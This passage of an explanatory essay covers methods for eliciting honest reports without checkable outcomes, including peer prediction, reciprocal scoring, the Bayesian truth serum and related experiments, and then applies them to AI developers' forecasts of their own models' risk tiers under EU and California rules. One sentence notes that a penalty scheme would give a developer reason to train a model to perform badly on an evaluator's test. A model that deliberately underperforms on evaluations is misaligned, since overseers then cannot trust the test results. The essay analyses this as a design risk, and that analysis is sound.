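Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that every method that uses only reports and requires no knowledge of how the signals are distributed has this weakness in some settings. Such a method can't distinguish the signal the principal wants from any other signal that reporters share.

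Their remedy is to check some of the reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few essays. The principal could then use peer prediction for the unchecked reports or pay a flat amount for them. Suppose careful reading takes a student effort worth 1 dollar and, if the essay is checked, earns 5 dollars more than judging by length. With flat pay for unchecked reports, the teacher has to check at least 20% of essays to make careful reading worthwhile. Now suppose the teacher uses peer prediction for unchecked reports, all the other students judge by length, and judging by length pays 5 dollars more than careful reading when there is no check. The teacher would have to check at least 60% of essays to persuade one student to read carefully.

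Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that this holds much more generally. For every method they knew of that doesn't require knowing the prior, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive equilibrium. A flat reward with checks also makes honesty each student's best choice, whatever the other students do. An earlier grading system built on this principle worked well over three years in a large class.

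This result weakens the case for peer prediction wherever a principal can check even a small share of reports, but not for questions that nobody can check, such as those about the distant future.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple method for such questions. The principal divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If each forecaster expects the other group to look for the truth, the best way to predict that group's median is to look for the truth too.

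Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would soon be answered. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and a third entered a random draw. The first two groups had almost the same typical error in their median forecasts, and both did better than the third. Judged on their whole forecast distributions, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

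This is encouraging, but the panel members were competing for a prize for actual accuracy. The test shows that people will work hard to match a panel that is trying to be right, but not what happens when nobody's pay depends on the truth.

Their second study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with and without various policies. The teams ranked 13 policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 in 2021, when almost 317,000 died in the first nine months. The teams' agreement about the policies is therefore weak evidence that the ranking was right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something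 other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at 15%.

Reciprocal scoring can reward people for guessing the consensus instead of using what they know. The economist in the earlier example had private research pointing to 6% growth when the public expected 2%, so their honest forecast was 4%. Suppose this economist is paid for matching a second economist who has equally good, independent research. The first expects the second's research to point to 4%, and therefore expects the second's honest forecast to be 3%, so the first does best to report 3%. If the second reasons the same way, the first's best report falls to 2.5%, and so on. In the only stable outcome of this kind, both report 2% and neither uses their research. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen's result that paying for closeness elicits common knowledge.

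Large teams that share their information reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. Karger and colleagues also recommend keeping team membership secret and having outside judges reward good reasoning. Another danger is that forecasters could match without doing any work, by all submitting the first figure from a web search. In Karger and colleagues' model, one forecaster known to work hard can prevent this if the prize is large enough and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

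*Evidence Markets* describes an alternative in which forecasters report one after another and the process may stop at random after any report. Earlier forecasters' pay depends on how well they predicted the final forecast. Later forecasters can learn from earlier reports, so forecasters have less reason to hide private information. Honest reporting is an equilibrium even though nobody ever sees the outcome.

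According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, a large tournament on the risk of human extinction used reciprocal scoring for very long-range questions, rewarding participants for guessing what others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on a short-term question that now has an answer, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI systems achieved on a mathematics benchmark, while experts in the field gave it 21.4%. Someone paid to match the superforecasters would have had a reason to move away from the experts' better forecast.

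### When everyone has the same stake

Reporters who share a stake have a reason to mislead in the same direction, unlike honest forecasters who all make the same mistake. Shnayder and colleagues say that peer prediction assumes no reviewer wants to bring a restaurant more business. Larger payments can outweigh such a stake if only one reviewer has it, because a lie will score badly against the others' honest reports. But if all the reviewers have it, larger payments strengthen the incentive to lie.

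Suppose every diner gains 10 dollars from a good review, and the principal pays 145 dollars per point of log score to offset this. A diner who has a bad meal but expects the others to say "high" however their meals were earns 41 dollars more from the scoring rule by also saying "high", on top of the 10 dollars. Doubling the payment per point would raise the 41 dollars to 82.

Suppose three AI developers each believe there is a 30% chance that their next models will cross a risk threshold, and each wants to stay below the regulator's limit of 25%. If all three report 24%, reciprocal scoring gives them a perfect score. If one of them honestly reported 30% while the others reported 24%, it would lose money on the score and face regulation. The developers don't have to conspire, since each can work out what the others will want to report.

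No formula that uses only the reports can distinguish honest forecasts from forecasts that every developer has shaded the same way. Three developers who believe 30% and report 24% send the regulator the same numbers as three who believe 24% and report it, so any formula must pay both groups the same. Asking more developers doesn't help if they all have the same reason to shade their forecasts.

Comparing reports is more useful when the reporters' stakes differ. Plosser and Santos could detect distorted estimates of loan risk because some banks were shorter of capital than others. If all the banks had been equally short, their estimates might have been equally low, and comparing them would not have revealed the distortion.

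## The Bayesian truth serum

The original form of peer prediction requires the principal to know the reporters' common prior, and most later forms need many similar questions. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed a method that needs only one multiple-choice question and doesn't require the principal to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of respondents will give each answer. The principal pays most for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

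### The two scores

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use the example of a survey that asks, "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" Suppose 30% say yes. The respondents' predictions have a geometric mean of 20% for yes and 80% for no. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) If xₖ is the share who gave answer k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it, everyone who gave that answer receives

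information score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ)

A yes earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, and a no earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Yes earns more, even though most people said no, because yes was more common than predicted.

The second score rewards accurate predictions. A respondent who predicted a share pₖ for each answer receives

prediction score = Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)

The prediction score is the log score, shifted so that a perfect prediction earns zero. Someone who predicted 20% yes loses 0.03, and someone who predicted 5% loses 0.32. A respondent's total is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is any positive number. With α at 1, a respondent who said yes and predicted 20% gets 0.38, and one who said no with the same prediction gets −0.16. The totals for all respondents then add up to zero, so any points some respondents gain are lost by others.

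Disagreement among the predictions raises the information scores a little. If half the respondents had predicted 10% yes and half 40%, the geometric mean would still be 20% for yes but 73% for no, so a no would lose only 0.05. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum as a training reward for language models, notes the same effect.

### Why honesty should pay

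Suppose everyone starts with the same belief, the common prior, that the share of people who have exaggerated their deductions is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Each person then treats their own case as evidence about others. People who have exaggerated now think there is a 75% chance that the share is 30%, and predict that 25% will say yes. People who haven't think there is a 44% chance, and predict that about 19% will.

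Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects 25% of people to say yes but knows that many others will predict only 19%, so they expect the group to underpredict yes. Someone who hasn't exaggerated expects 81% to say no but knows that some others will predict only 75%, so they expect the group to underpredict no. Each person expects their own true answer to be surprisingly common, even if they think they are in the minority.

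The table shows the information scores when everyone else is honest. If the true share is 30%, the geometric means of the predictions are 20.4% and 79.3%, close to those in the first example.

| Answer given | Score if the share is 30% | Score if the share is 10% | Average expected by someone who has exaggerated | Average expected by someone who hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.38 | −0.66 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
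| No | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

The proof works by showing that the information score is a log score in another form. Suppose the true share is 30%, and consider what other respondents would learn from one person's yes. Someone who answered no gives the 30% share a 44% chance, and hearing about the yes would raise this to 70%. Someone who answered yes would go from 75% to 90%. Averaging over the 70% who said no and the 30% who said yes gives

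0.7 ln(0.70/0.4375) + 0.3 ln(0.90/0.75) = 0.38

which is the score for yes in the table. In general, an answer's information score is the average amount by which it would raise other people's log score for the true share. The respondent can't change what the others believed beforehand. Their updated beliefs have the best expected log score when the answer they learn is true, because a log score is highest on average for the probabilities that the real evidence supports.

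Respondents must share a common prior so that people with the same answer make the same prediction and everyone knows what the other group will predict. Suppose someone has exaggerated but has also read a confidential audit and is nearly sure that the share is 10%. They expect to lose 0.66 by saying yes and to gain 0.11 by saying no, so they do better by lying. The population must be large so that the share who say yes is close to the underlying 10% or 30% and no single respondent noticeably changes the averages.

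The argument also depends on people treating their own answers as evidence about others' answers, which they seem to do. In a 1977 experiment that Weaver and Prelec describe, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than students who were not.

Honesty is still only one equilibrium. If everybody says no and predicts that everybody will, they all score zero. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's result that the average information score is highest in the honest equilibrium. But with α at 1, the average total score is zero in every equilibrium, so honest respondents as a group score no higher than respondents who all say no. With a smaller α they do score higher, though in the tax example by at most about 0.03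 per person.

### Smaller groups and simpler questions

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows that the original formula can reward lying in a group of three. In the paper's example, a respondent with a high signal believes there is a 76% chance that another respondent also has one, while a respondent with a low signal puts that chance at 34%. If the other two are honest, a respondent with a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting "high" and 0.30 for reporting "low". The small-group version of the original formula scores a respondent against each of the others in turn, and leaves out both people's answers when it estimates how common "high" is. In a group of three, the estimate therefore rests on one answer and, after an adjustment to avoid zeros, can only be one third or two thirds. Even if the remaining person says "high",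 the estimate of two thirds is below the 76% that person predicted, so "high" scores as less common than expected. In a very large group, the same respondent would expect 0.19 for answering honestly and −0.24 for lying.

Their solution uses three respondents at a time. The principal takes the second respondent's prediction and raises it if the first answers "high" or lowers it by the same amount if the first answers "low". It then scores the result against the third respondent's answer with a quadratic rule, under which a figure closer to the true probability has a better expected score. Suppose the second respondent has a low signal and predicts 34%, which the principal moves to either 68% or 0%. If the first respondent has a high signal, the probability given both signals is 66%, so an honest answer produces the much closer figure, 68%. The same holds for any prediction, because the two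 possible moves are equal in size and an honest answer always moves the prediction in the right direction. The principal also scores the first respondent's own prediction against the third's answer.

This version works for three or more people and never charges anyone, but it allows only two answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended it to more than two. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) extended it to signals on a continuous scale, if the prior is smooth, like a normal distribution. Witkowski and Parkes also have a version for respondents with different priors, which asks each respondent for a prediction before and after receiving a signal. This could work for hotel guests, who can be asked before and after their stay, but not for people who already hold an opinion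 when the survey begins.

Two other designs replace the formula with something easier to explain. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews both. In Baillon's Bayesian market, respondents who say yes buy an asset from the principal, and those who say no sell one to the principal. The asset pays one cent for each percentage point of respondents who say yes. In the tax example, people who have exaggerated expect it to pay 25 cents and the others expect about 19. If the principal sets the price at 22 cents, each group expects to gain about 3 cents by answering honestly and to lose as much by lying. Respondents don't have to state a prediction, but the price must fall between the two groups' expectations, and the market handles only yes-or-no questions.

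Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and others published in 2019, adds a second question whose answer the principal can check. In Lehmann's example, the first question is how much of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and the second is whether a company will reach a particular fusion milestone by 2030. Respondents earn a score for their own answer to the second question, plus the average score of the people who gave the same answer to the first. Suppose a sceptic gives the milestone a 10% chance and expects other sceptics to say the same, while enthusiasts say 60%. The sceptic then expects an average Brier score of 0.09 for the other sceptics and 0.34 for the enthusiasts. Since a lower Brier score is better, the sceptic does best to give the sceptics' answer about 2100.

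This works only if respondents think the two answers go together. In Warsaw, Zawojska and Krawczyk used choice matching to ask what people would pay for solar panels, with a second question about spending on reforestation. According to Lehmann, only 54% of people surveyed thought willingness to pay for one went with willingness to pay for the other, and up to 25% thought the opposite.

### Surprisingly popular answers

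In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same pair of questions to look for the correct answer when the majority may be wrong. Their "surprisingly popular" algorithm chooses the answer that gets a larger share of responses than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the average prediction is that 75% will say yes. "No" gets 35% of the answers but only 25% of the predictions, so the algorithm chooses "no", which is correct. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, whereas those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

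The algorithm combines answers after people have given them, without paying them or giving them any other reason to be honest. It is therefore useful to a principal whose respondents are sincere but often mistaken. In the original tests it chose the right answer more often than a majority vote, but Lehmann reports that it did not do significantly better in a later study by Wilkening and colleagues. Related methods for combining probabilities have helped less as the questions became more realistic. For college basketball games, their error was only about 1% lower than that of a simple average.

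### Does the formula work, or the announcement?

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was either lying or careless. Some participants learned that a scoring method from an MIT professor, published in *Science*, rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would get 25 dollars. The experimenters gave 25 dollars to a random third of the other participants. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

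| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Random prize | 58% | 20% |
| Random prize and 10 cents per item | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum and 10 cents per item | 57% | 14% |

In another of their experiments, people who earned 15 cents per item claimed to recognise 21% of the invented items under the truth serum and 52% after signing an oath to be honest. The researchers also held votes on whether every participant should give 4 dollars to an arts agency. In favour were 44% of voters when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical with truth serum payments. Barrage and Lee had found a weaker effect in a similar experiment, with 40% in favour when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% with the truth serum.

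John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed 2,155 psychologists anonymously about ten dubious practices. The researchers told one group that a donation to charity would be larger if their answers were truthful, and gave them a link to Prelec's paper. This group admitted more to nine of the ten practices, but only two of the differences met the study's strict test of significance. Admissions rose from 15.6% to 22.5% for stopping data collection early after getting the desired result, from 27% to 35% for claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding, and from 0.6% to 1.7% for falsifying data. The survey also asked what share of offenders would admit to each practice. Lehmann objects that this question shows that the researchers expected some respondents to lie, although under their method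 honesty is guaranteed to be a respondent's best strategy only if the others are honest.

None of these experimenters explained the formula, but they told people that honesty would pay. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to telling people they are connected to a lie detector. The announcement would have the same effect if the experimenter handed out the money at random, as long as people believed the claim. In the oath experiment, though, participants saw after each item what their answer had earned, so they could also have learned from the payments. In a large online experiment by Frank and colleagues, people reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for heads and high numbers. The announcement reduced exaggeration, and showing people their scores after each report added little. Lehmann concludes that the announcement produces a small but robust improvement,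 and that evidence for the formulas themselves is sparse and weak.

Two registered reports, studies whose methods reviewers approved before the data were collected, cast doubt on whether even the announcement has an effect. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) asked 706 people seven questions from experimental philosophy, such as whether torture is ever permissible. An earlier study had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of them. In the new study it changed none significantly, though the p-value for one question was 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. Schoenegger and Verheyen accept that their study could have missed small effects.

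Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the truth serum to make people admit to more unpopular views. Instead, average agreement, on a scale from 10 to 50, was lower with the truth serum (about 23) than with ordinary pay (25.0). Paying some bonuses halfway through, to show that the promise was real, made no difference. Announcing the truth serum may have made people more careful to look good. Neville and Williams also acknowledge that they may have misjudged which views were unpopular, since a young and educated sample might readily agree that younger workers are more productive.

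Only a few experiments test the payments without telling participants that honesty is best. Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people for each answer without explaining how the payments were calculated, and these people claimed to recognise invented items less often as the survey went on. But they made no predictions, and their payments were fixed using scores from an earlier experiment, so no other participant could change them. They learned which answers paid. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran a better test, using a modified Bayesian market. They explained the payments in full and never said that honesty was best. Participants did more unpaid work to get useful information than those on a flat fee, though less than those who could bet on the true outcome. This is the best evidence that payments of this kind can change behaviour, but it comes from a simpler design than Prelec's formula.

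Many of the surveys also gave bonuses only to the highest scorers. As in other contests, the answer with the highest expected score does not always give the best chance of winning a bonus. So even if Prelec's theorem held for these respondents, it would not prove the experimenters' claim that honesty paid best.

### Forecasts and large stakes

The truth serum is less suited to probability forecasts than to opinions. A principal could ask each forecaster to choose a range, such as 20–30%, and to predict how many others will choose each range. But the formula treats the ranges as unrelated labels, so 20–30% gets no credit for being close to 30–40%. In Zhou and colleagues' study of long-range energy forecasts, experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, would have earned high scores, while those who expected 26–50% would have had negative scores. Lehmann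 takes this as a sign that the method's assumptions had failed.

Forecasters also rarely differ by just one signal. Two people who both say 30% may have different evidence, and so expect different answers from their colleagues. Lehmann notes that the two questions make it easy to check whether respondents share a prior, but that no study reports doing so.

If the outcome will be known soon, the principal should use an ordinary scoring rule, because it makes honesty each forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do. For distant outcomes, choice matching seems more promising, since it bases part of the payment on events the principal will see. *Collective Revelation* describes another method, which is intended for estimates such as the prevalence of a disease and allows for some experts being better informed than others.

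Any of these payments must outweigh what a respondent gains by lying. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, claiming to recognise everything would have earned a participant about 4 dollars more than honesty, so the experimenters deliberately made the expected prize twice as large. Suppose a regulator asks many AI developers whether they put the risk from their next model at 25% or more, and the answers follow the same pattern as in the tax example. A developer whose honest answer is yes loses only 0.19 points on average by saying no. If a yes costs it 10 million dollars in regulation, each point must be worth about 53 million dollars for honesty to pay. An honest yes would then earn the developer 20 million or cost it 35 million, depending on how many others said yes. A firm with this much at stake will check whether honesty pays, though a survey respondent may take it on trust.

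As with other forms of peer prediction, larger payments don't help if all the developers want to avoid regulation. Suppose they choose between ranges of ten percentage points, and all believe the risk is between 15% and 45%. Each reports the range below the one it believes, so a developer that believes 25–35% reports 15–25%, and each predicts that the others will do the same. Every false answer is then exactly as common, and as surprising, as the honest answer it replaced. All the developers get the same scores as if they had all been honest. If only one switched to the truth, it would expect a lower score and a greater risk of regulation.

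## AI developers' forecasts of their own models

Real AI developers, unlike the fictional one in the earlier examples, already have to give a regulator forecasts of this kind. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, who can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers large-scale dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

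### What developers must forecast

Companies that sign the chapter write a framework that sorts such dangers into risk tiers, usually by what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must include estimates of when they reasonably foresee having a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The estimates may be ranges of dates or probability distributions, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Companies must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

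This leaves a lot of room for vague forecasts. "Between 2027 and 2030" is a permitted answer, but nobody can score it without knowing how much probability the company puts on that range. The companies also define the tiers themselves. Under the chapter, what they tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, about future developments is "subject to change". Measure 1.1 includes no reward for accurate forecasts or penalty for inaccurate ones.

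On 27 March 2026, a taskforce of the Commission and the companies that have signed the code discussed collecting anonymised, pooled forecasts once or twice a year. It is unclear what came of the idea. The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists the topics as how companies monitor models after release, when they may relax their limits because a competitor has released something unsafe, and copyright. It does not mention pooled forecasts.

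The AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026), but it still has to work largely with the companies' own definitions of safety. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of the riskiest class of models got extra questions.

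California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, though the state does not require dated forecasts. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer who sincerely and reasonably expects a low risk does not break it by turning out to be wrong. A developer who believes the risk is 30% but reports 24% might break it, if a court considered the six-point difference material. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

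The developers' published frameworks and risk reports deal mostly with what present models can do, and the definitions in them change. A 2025 forecasting survey asked whether the risk level for persuasion in OpenAI's framework would rise from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category that April, so the question never got an answer, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic reworded its thresholds in more detail in its August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such changes may have good reasons, but a forecast about a risk level is only useful if the level's definition stays the same until the forecast date.

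### Reasons to shade in both directions

A developer gains by giving regulators a low probability or a late date for a dangerous model, because a regulator who expects one soon may require expensive precautions. Investors and recruits want to hear that powerful models are close, so the developer gains by giving them a high probability or an early date. Warnings of danger can also help a developer, because they make its product sound powerful and support rules that would bind its competitors too.

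Developers also have reasons to be candid. Their employees know a good deal and can leak it. Developers will need regulators to believe them again next year, and they need realistic forecasts themselves to decide how many chips to buy.

If a developer gives every audience the same forecast, its incentives to understate and overstate partly cancel. In the earlier example, the regulator responded gradually to the forecast, so each point of understatement saved the developer 500,000 dollars. With a Brier payment scaled to 1 billion dollars, the developer understated its forecast by 2.5 points. If each point of understatement also raised its funding costs by 300,000 dollars, it would understate by only 1 point.

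A developer can escape this conflict by talking to investors about capability and to regulators about danger, but the regulator can compare the two accounts. If a company tells investors that its models will automate research by 2027, it should have to explain a regulatory filing that forecasts the corresponding risk tier for 2030. The regulator can't easily tell which incentive is stronger, though, so it may not even know whether a forecast is biased upward or downward. It therefore can't use a compensation rule to cancel the developer's stake, because that requires knowing the stake fairly precisely.

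### Public forecasts and what happened

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in October 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to make this testable. It counts the prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously still can't do AI research with virtually no human help. Redwood put the chance that the prediction would come true at about 6%, mainly because the length of the software tasks that AI could complete was growing too slowly. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise one with earlier milestones.

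In early December 2026 the question is still open. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

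Redwood also points out that Anthropic never gave a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while other statements from the company used words like "could". If Anthropic meant 50%, a failed prediction would be only weak evidence about its judgment. Someone who initially trusted Anthropic's 50% and Redwood's 6% equally would, after a failure, think there was a 65% chance that Redwood's figure was the better one. A success would be much stronger evidence, and would lead them to think there was an 89% chance that Anthropic's figure was better.

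Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Redwood judged that this had not come true, though the answer depended on what one counted. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The prediction therefore seems to have been wrong mainly about timing. The share of code written by AI was also a poor quantity to forecast, since AI can write most of the lines without making engineers much faster. When Redwood wrote, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 20–40%.

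OpenAI has published goals instead of forecasts. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail. Neither goal came with a probability or a test for whether it had been met, so neither can be scored. Missing a goal is also not evidence that anyone misreported a belief.

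In February 2025, OpenAI made a forecast that seemed to go against its own interest. In the safety documentation for its deep research tool, it warned that it expected its models would soon be able to give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. In July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having this capability, but it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence. OpenAI therefore made the forecast and also judged whether it had come true.

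Outside forecasters' record is better documented. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
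| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did worse on questions further from benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach 16 billion dollars, and it reached 30.4 billion. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score on those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge their accuracy.

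Some of these forecasters went wrong by assuming that developers would hide bad news. Many thought that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny, and Epoch thinks that some made the same mistake about OpenAI's risk levels. This is weak evidence against presuming that developers always report their models as safer than they are.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence. The leaders' stake in the answer could explain this gap, but so could inside information, or people who expect rapid progress choosing to work at AI companies. Neither the gap nor a forecast turning out wrong shows that anyone misreported what they believed.

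Comparing a company's private and public statements is more informative. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and nothing here shows that it was insincere. But it left out the uncertainty, which matters most near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models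 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Scores, menus and pools

Paying developers for accurate forecasts looks unworkable. A developer might cross only one or two tiers in a year, so collecting the 109 independent forecasts needed to expose a 10-point lie would take decades. The payments would also have to be very large. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged about $840 million each in monthly revenue at the end of 2025. If a forecast of 25% or more led a regulator to delay for one month a model that brings in a tenth of such a company's revenue, the developer would lose about $84 million. A developer that believes the probability is 30% would report it honestly only if the Brier payment were scaled to about $34 billion, which is more than the three companies' combined annual revenue at that rate.

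A menu of two contracts would be far cheaper. The developer could either accept the month's delay or launch at once and pay a penalty if an independent evaluator finds within a year that the model has crossed the tier. If the penalty is 336 million dollars, four times the cost of the delay, launching is the better choice only if the developer thinks the chance of crossing is below 25%. This works like a compensation rule, except that the regulator never has to pay the developer.

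The regulator must still know how much a delay would cost the developer. If it would cost 120 million dollars, the developer will launch if it puts the chance below 36%, and if it would cost 50 million, the developer will accept delay if it puts the chance above 15%. A small company might be unable to pay the penalty, so the regulator would want the money deposited as a bond. The 336 million dollar penalty also gives the developer an incentive to train a model that performs badly on the evaluator's test, or to dispute what the tier means. Companies that now voluntarily declare that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did, would probably stop.

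Pooling forecasts reduces what each developer can gain by understating its own. Suppose ten developers report to a trusted third party, who passes only the average to the regulator. (The code's drafters assumed that the code would cover about 5 to 15 companies.) A developer who reports 24% instead of 30% then lowers the average by only 0.6 percentage points. If the regulator responds gradually, each point of understatement is worth 50,000 dollars to the developer instead of 500,000. If the third party also scored each developer privately, a Brier payment scaled to 100 million dollars would limit understatement to 2.5 points. Without the pool, the same limit would require a payment scaled to 1 billion dollars.

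Pooling developers' forecasts anonymously does little for honesty unless each developer is also scored privately. A developer whose forecast has any influence on the average gains by shifting it as far as possible, and anonymity protects the developer from embarrassment later. Using the median limits the effect of one extreme report. But if all ten developers lower their forecasts by six points, the median also falls by six points, and comparing the reports won't expose the bias because the developers share the same incentive. The pool also needs common definitions, because if each company forecasts its own tiers, the average combines the probabilities of ten different events.

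### Sealed forecasts and other forecasters

A developer could deposit an encrypted forecast that a registrar would open two years later. Regulators and investors couldn't react to the forecast before then, so the developer would gain little by misreporting it. The developer would also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file, so it couldn't rewrite the forecast with hindsight. The registrar would have to accept only one deposit per question, or a developer could submit several forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one.

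But the regulator can't use a sealed forecast when it has to make a decision. If it also asks for an open forecast on the same question, a developer that distorts the open one will seal the same number so that the two match. Sealing therefore works best for forecasts that the developer makes for its own use, because errors in those cost it money. METR's list of the data that Anthropic showed it, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes such forecasts of a future model's metrics.

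Short-term questions about named tests would produce outcomes faster, but a test stops being informative once models score close to the top. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated in this way by August 2026. A developer can also train a model for a known test, so an outside evaluator would have to run versions that the developer had not seen. Results for the same model also tend to be correlated, because a strong new model tends to do well on every test. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.3, ten questions provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 3.0, so asking more questions about the same model adds little.

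The principal could also ask the developer's staff. Redwood notes that Anthropic's official prediction may not match what most of its employees think, and a confidential survey could show the difference. Employees who own shares have some of the same incentive to misreport as the company, but one person's answer barely changes the average, so they gain little by misreporting. They do have to trust that their employer won't learn their answers. Outside forecasters may have no stake in the forecast, but as METR's surprise at Anthropic's progress suggests, they can be honest and still wrong because they haven't seen the evidence that employees have.

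### Liability for false forecasts

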